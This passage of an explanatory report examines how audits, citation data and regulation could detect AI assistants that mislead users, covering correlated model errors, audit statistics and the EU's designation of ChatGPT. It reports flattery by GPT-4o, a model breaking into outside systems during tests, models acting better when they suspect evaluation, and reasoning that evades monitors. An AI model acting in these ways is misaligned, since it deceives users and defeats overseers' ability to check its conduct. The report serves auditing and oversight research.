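### Which changes would show up in citation counts?

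Citation counts are best at detecting changes in which sources an assistant shows. They are much worse at detecting changes in what it says.

| Change | Likely effect on citation counts | Effect on wording |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's instructions, May 2025 | Little or none | Unrelated political claims |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Little or none | Flattery and agreement |
| Posts on a popular website | New pages appear, but the site's total barely moves | New claims, mostly on obscure subjects |
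| Propaganda that reaches an assistant through Wikipedia | None, since Wikipedia gets the citation | False claims |
| Generative engine optimisation | Some pages gain and others lose | Some brands may get more space |
| Licensing deals | Partners may gain | Unknown |

An earlier change to Grok would have been easier to detect from its citations. In February 2025, its prompt included an instruction that suppressed sources critical of Elon Musk and Donald Trump, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. A count of the sources Grok cited about either man could have shown that some had disappeared.

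Citations can also change a lot while the wording stays much the same. After ChatGPT's change on August 8, 2026, in-text citations rose by about two thirds, but the share of answers mentioning brands tracked by Searchable fell only from 40.5% to 37.6%. Mentions of individual brands could have changed more, because gains for some would offset losses for others in the average.

Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell from about 3.8% to 0.5% in the same month, according to provisional Promptwatch data reported by mythos.one. The marketing agency 97th Floor thinks ChatGPT still uses Reddit to gauge what people think of a product but no longer cites it. That is plausible, since assistants do use pages they don't cite, but citations would also have fallen if ChatGPT had stopped reading Reddit. To find out which happened, someone would have to check whether what ChatGPT says about products also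 changed.

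## Would these measurements reveal an assistant that misleads its users?

If an assistant began misleading people often and obviously, users would notice and complain. But a rare or subtle slant could last for months without showing up in any of the measurements covered so far. Traffic data contain almost no information about whether answers are true, and most audits are too small to catch a fault that affects one answer in 10,000.

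### When many people ask the same assistant

Suppose a hundred neighbours each guess how much weedkiller to use on a lawn. Some guess too high and others too low, so the average is probably close to right. Anyone whose guess is far off soon meets a neighbour who disagrees. If all hundred ask the same assistant and it gives double the right dose, the average is double too, and nobody has a different figure to compare it with.

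Sources that tend to make the same errors provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, as Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. In the simplest case, n opinions are equally reliable and the errors of every pair have the same correlation, ρ:

**effective number of independent opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

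The formula comes from the error in an average. If each opinion's error has a variance (average squared error) of σ², the average of n independent opinions has a variance of σ² ÷ n. A correlation of ρ between the errors multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, because each error tends to move with the n − 1 others. Dividing n by the same factor gives the number of independent opinions whose average is equally precise.

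If people's errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten opinions are worth 1.8 independent ones and a thousand are worth 1.998. The number never exceeds 2, however many people there are. For a positive correlation ρ, the limit is 1 ÷ ρ, as *Odds Law* (2026) explains for groups that vote. A correlation of 0.5 would arise if half the variance in each person's error came from a shared assistant and half from their own misjudgements.

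Sharing an assistant can still leave each person better informed. Suppose people working alone have an error variance of 100, and an assistant cuts this to 20, but half of the remaining variance comes from errors everyone shares. The average of 1,000 people's guesses then has a variance of about 10 (20 ÷ 2), compared with 0.1 (100 ÷ 1,000) if they had worked alone. The 0.1 is too low, since people's errors were never fully independent. Someone treating a lawn cares only about their own dose, so they clearly benefit from the assistant. Elections and markets combine many people's judgements, so they depend more on errors cancelling out.

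### Do different assistants make the same mistakes?

Using several assistants helps less than it might seem, because their errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. That baseline is too low, because one wrong option is usually more plausible than the others. But the overlap was larger among more accurate models, even those from different companies, so it may grow as models improve.

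*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a user could not have known which one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula directly. Nine models from seven companies judged whether one sentence followed from another, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.391:

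9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes

Adding more models like these could never raise the figure above about 2.6 votes. The comparable figure for human annotators was 5.8. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, while nine independent models of the same accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. However, the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 annotators had chosen, so a defensible reading that the models shared and most annotators didn't would count as a shared error.

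The highest correlation comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), in which GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated the probability of 568 events. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for people. The 0.77 probably overstates how alike the models' mistakes were, because Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who gave every coin toss a 50% chance of heads would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, though neither would have made a mistake.

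Switching to another model from the same company is especially unlikely to help. *HalluScore* (2026) measured how often models made up facts in answer to the same questions, and found overlaps of 62% to 70% between pairs of Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen models. GPT-5 made up fewer facts, and these overlapped less with those of other models.

### Is this worse than relying on newspapers or Google?

People depended on a few gatekeepers long before AI assistants. A handful of broadcasters and newspapers once supplied most national news, and Google has handled most web searches for two decades. People who rely on the same source have always shared some of its errors. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analysed a large forecasting tournament in which teammates could see one another's forecasts. Pairs of teammates were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams, but forecasters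 who had only received the same training were not wrong together more often.

An assistant writes a new answer for each person, and usually nobody else sees it. A newspaper prints the same mistake in every copy, so a rival can point it out and the paper can publish a correction. If the assistant's developer later fixes a fault, the people who read the earlier answers are unlikely to hear about it.

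Drawing on thousands of websites, as assistants do, gives little protection when the fault is in the model itself.

The danger is still fairly small for news, because very few people use AI as their main source. Health is more of a worry, since far more people ask chatbots about it and they may have no other source to check.

There is also little evidence so far that models' shared errors have spread to people. Spiro looked at 179 forecasting questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. Human forecasts moved in the models' direction, but no more than would be expected if people were simply moving toward the correct answers. But the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and its forecasters were more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models.

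### Error, slant or misalignment

An assistant might keep recommending one brand of weedkiller over a better one for any of three reasons:

- **Honest error.** The model learned from text full of the brand's marketing, or its search returned poor pages.
- **Deliberate slant.** The developer told the model to favour the brand, or trained it to.
- **Misalignment.** The model has an aim or disposition that its developer didn't intend. It might have learned in training that people reward a confident recommendation of a familiar name.

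The instruction that made Grok ignore sources critical of Elon Musk was a deliberate slant, while the flattering version of GPT-4o was a mild case of misalignment. The categories can overlap, since a company might notice a tendency it never intended and keep it because users like it.

Traffic data can't distinguish these causes or even show that anything is wrong. The brand's website might get more visits in all three cases, but it would also get more if the product were good or ChatGPT made its links larger. An audit could compare the recommendation with independent product tests and find it poor, but it wouldn't show why the assistant made it, because the answer's wording could be identical in all three cases. Finding the cause requires access to the model's instructions, training records or internal workings.

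Comparing rival assistants is most useful for detecting deliberate slant. Competing companies have little reason to favour the same brand of weedkiller, so if one assistant praises a brand and the others don't, an investigator has a good lead. Unintentional errors are harder to catch this way because models share so many of them. Misalignment may be harder to detect than deliberate slant but easier than unintentional errors, since companies use similar training methods and their assistants could flatter users in similar ways.

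Agreement between assistants would be strong evidence if their errors were independent. If three assistants were each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors were independent, a unanimous answer would be right 98.5% of the time (0.8³ ÷ (0.8³ + 0.2³)). In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) warn that shared errors make unanimity less reassuring, and that people often treat related sources as independent.

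Disagreement is also common among assistants with nothing wrong with them. Sasahara and colleagues cite pairs of leading models that disagreed on 16% to 38% of multiple-choice questions despite similar accuracy. An investigator would therefore need to find a consistent pattern of disagreement. Few ordinary users will look for such a pattern, because most regularly use only one chatbot app.

### How many answers would an audit have to check?

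Suppose one answer in 10,000 is slanted. An audit that checks 3,000 random answers, slightly more than the broadcasters' main 2025 audit, would probably find none:

**chance of missing every slanted answer = (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000 = 74%**

ChatGPT may give about a billion informational answers every day. If one in 10,000 were slanted, that would be 100,000 slanted answers a day, but auditors would have to check about 30,000 random answers for a 95% chance of catching at least one.

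Auditors would also have to recognise the misleading answers. If an AI judge wrongly flagged 1% of good answers, an audit of 30,000 answers would produce about 300 false alarms and three real cases. People would have to check all of these by hand, and journalists in the broadcasters' study sometimes needed hours to check one answer.

Targeted questions make slant much easier to detect if it is concentrated on one subject. For example, if one answer in 10,000 is slanted, and all the slanted answers concern one politician who comes up in one question in 1,000, then 10% of the answers about that politician are slanted.

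| What the auditors check | Chance of finding no slanted answer |
|---|---|
| 3,000 random answers | 74% |
| 30,000 random answers | 5% |
| 10 answers about the politician | 35% |
| 50 answers about the politician | 0.5% |

The hard part is choosing the subject. Covering 1,000 subjects with 50 questions each would take 50,000 questions, more than the random audit. But the targeted audit would find about five slanted answers on the same politician, which would look much more suspicious than five faults on unrelated subjects.

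Some slants wouldn't make any single answer look wrong. An assistant might recommend one of two equally good weedkillers 55% of the time instead of 50%. Auditors would need to ask the question about 800 times to have an 80% chance of telling this apart from luck. They could also swap the names of two politicians or products in otherwise identical questions and see whether the assistant treats them differently.

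Audits also have to run often, because companies can change an assistant and reverse the change within hours. If a fault lasted eight hours, a weekly test at a random time would have about a 5% chance of falling within that period. A daily test would have a one in three chance, and an hourly test would certainly do so. To detect the fault, the test would also have to include a question that brought it out.

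In real conversations, people bring up things that auditors might never think to ask about. They mention their age, their illness or how they vote, and the assistant may adjust its answer. A slant that appears only after someone has revealed their politics wouldn't show up in answers to short, anonymous questions.

Searches of real records can miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into outside computer systems during security tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. While preparing records for METR, an outside evaluation group, it discovered that the search had overlooked some transcripts of tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident.

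Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, mostly records of tests and training rather than customers' conversations. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the search found no further incidents of similar severity. This shows that a company can search on the necessary scale, but software can easily find web addresses, while a slightly unfair description of a politician has no comparable marker. If a judge with a 1% false alarm rate checked a billion answers, it would wrongly flag about 10 million.

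### Do models behave differently when tested?

An audit is also misleading if the model behaves better during the audit than in ordinary use. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and neither proves that the model changed its behaviour. It would also help to know how often the same model considers this in ordinary use. If it suspects a test nearly all the time, the suspicion doesn't help it tell an auditor from a customer.

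Anthropic has tried to measure whether recognizing a test affects what a model does. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic didn't estimate how much the behaviour changed, or whether it became better or worse.

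*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at a rigged task, but in 7% when the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and the author calls the work very tentative.

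If recognition cut the rate of slanted answers by the same proportion, an audit of 3,000 answers would miss the slant 94% of the time instead of 74%.

Models can also do worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests with how they made similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and the results moved in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

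That may explain the change in Fable 5.2, because the added line mentioned behaviour as well as testing. If so, auditors have more reason to conceal which behaviour they are testing for than to conceal the test itself.

Test recognition should matter less for everyday questions. The experiments above involved agents doing long tasks, which can look artificial. An auditor's question about weeds can be word for word the same as a gardener's, with nothing in it to indicate a test. The company could still identify an auditor from the account, or from hundreds of near-identical questions, and give that account an unslanted version of the assistant. Auditors can guard against this by spreading their questions across many people's ordinary accounts.

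Reading a model's written reasoning might reveal why it gave a misleading answer, but this method is becoming less reliable. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI's tests found that GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. The article also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it. AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that some of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening faster than AISI's researchers had expected.

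### What would make misleading answers easier to find?

Four remedies would each fill a different gap.

| Remedy | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Standing public audits | Changes in answers over time | Subjects the auditors didn't think of |
| Researchers' access to logs | What users really asked and read | Faults the search wasn't designed to find |
| Published behaviour changes | When to test, and for what | Changes the company hides or doesn't notice |
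| Incident reports | How a known fault arose | Faults the company never finds or reports |

A standing audit would put questions to every large assistant each day and publish the results. Some questions should stay the same so that auditors can see how the answers change. Others should be secret and rotate, because companies could train their models to do well on published questions. The auditors would also need a guaranteed right to test. The UK AI Security Institute depends on companies' cooperation to test models before release, and Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it, the first time the company had bypassed the institute.

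Researchers could study a company's logs without reading people's conversations. For example, they could write software that sorts answers about weedkiller by the brand recommended. The company would run it on its own logs and return only weekly totals, leaving out any group small enough to identify someone. OpenAI already publishes totals from conversations that no human has read, though it chooses the categories. Outsiders would have to trust the company to run the software on complete records, but they could check the totals against logs that users donate.

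A public list of changes to models, instructions and search systems would reduce the work of auditing, because auditors could concentrate on the days before and after each change. The list would work best for accidental faults, since a company that wanted to slant its answers would be unlikely to announce it.

Companies publish some evidence of problems with their own models. *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) describes one such disclosure in September. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers the company's fixed tests, its monitoring of models during training and internal use, and its adversarial audits, and explains the limitations of each. Companies can identify causes in these reports that outsiders couldn't. But they also decide what to look for and what to publish, so the reports are least useful for detecting deliberate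 slant.

### The EU's new rules for ChatGPT

The European Union is about to make some of these remedies compulsory. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online services. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search feature, according to *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* (Southern, 2026).

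OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the Digital Services Act, which requires it to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of its service, including risks to elections, fundamental rights, minors and people's physical and mental health (European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The Act doesn't require answers to be accurate in general. A pattern of false answers about voting rules or medicines would probably count as a systemic risk, but bad advice about lawns wouldn't.

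The law also requires independent audits and gives outside researchers access to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, describe two kinds of access. Researchers vetted by regulators can request internal data to study systemic risks. Other researchers, including those at nonprofits, have a right to the service's publicly visible data. This second right is probably less useful for ChatGPT than for a social network, because most ChatGPT conversations are private.

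The same system already covers Google's AI answers in search. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, is using vetted access to investigate whether AI Overviews harm media pluralism by taking clicks from news sites. This access could provide more information than the British rule for Google, under which websites get figures on links and clicks but no error rate.

OpenAI will also have to publish a database of the adverts it shows in ChatGPT. Researchers could then look for signs that ChatGPT favours advertisers by comparing its answers about them with its answers about similar companies that don't advertise.

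The largest uncertainty is which answers the rules cover. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that the designation applies to the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information but not to its conversational part. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the designation could reach further, because OpenAI must also assess "related systems", and the chat feature is arguably one. Since most of ChatGPT's answers involve no web search, Stan's reading could leave most of them outside the new duties.
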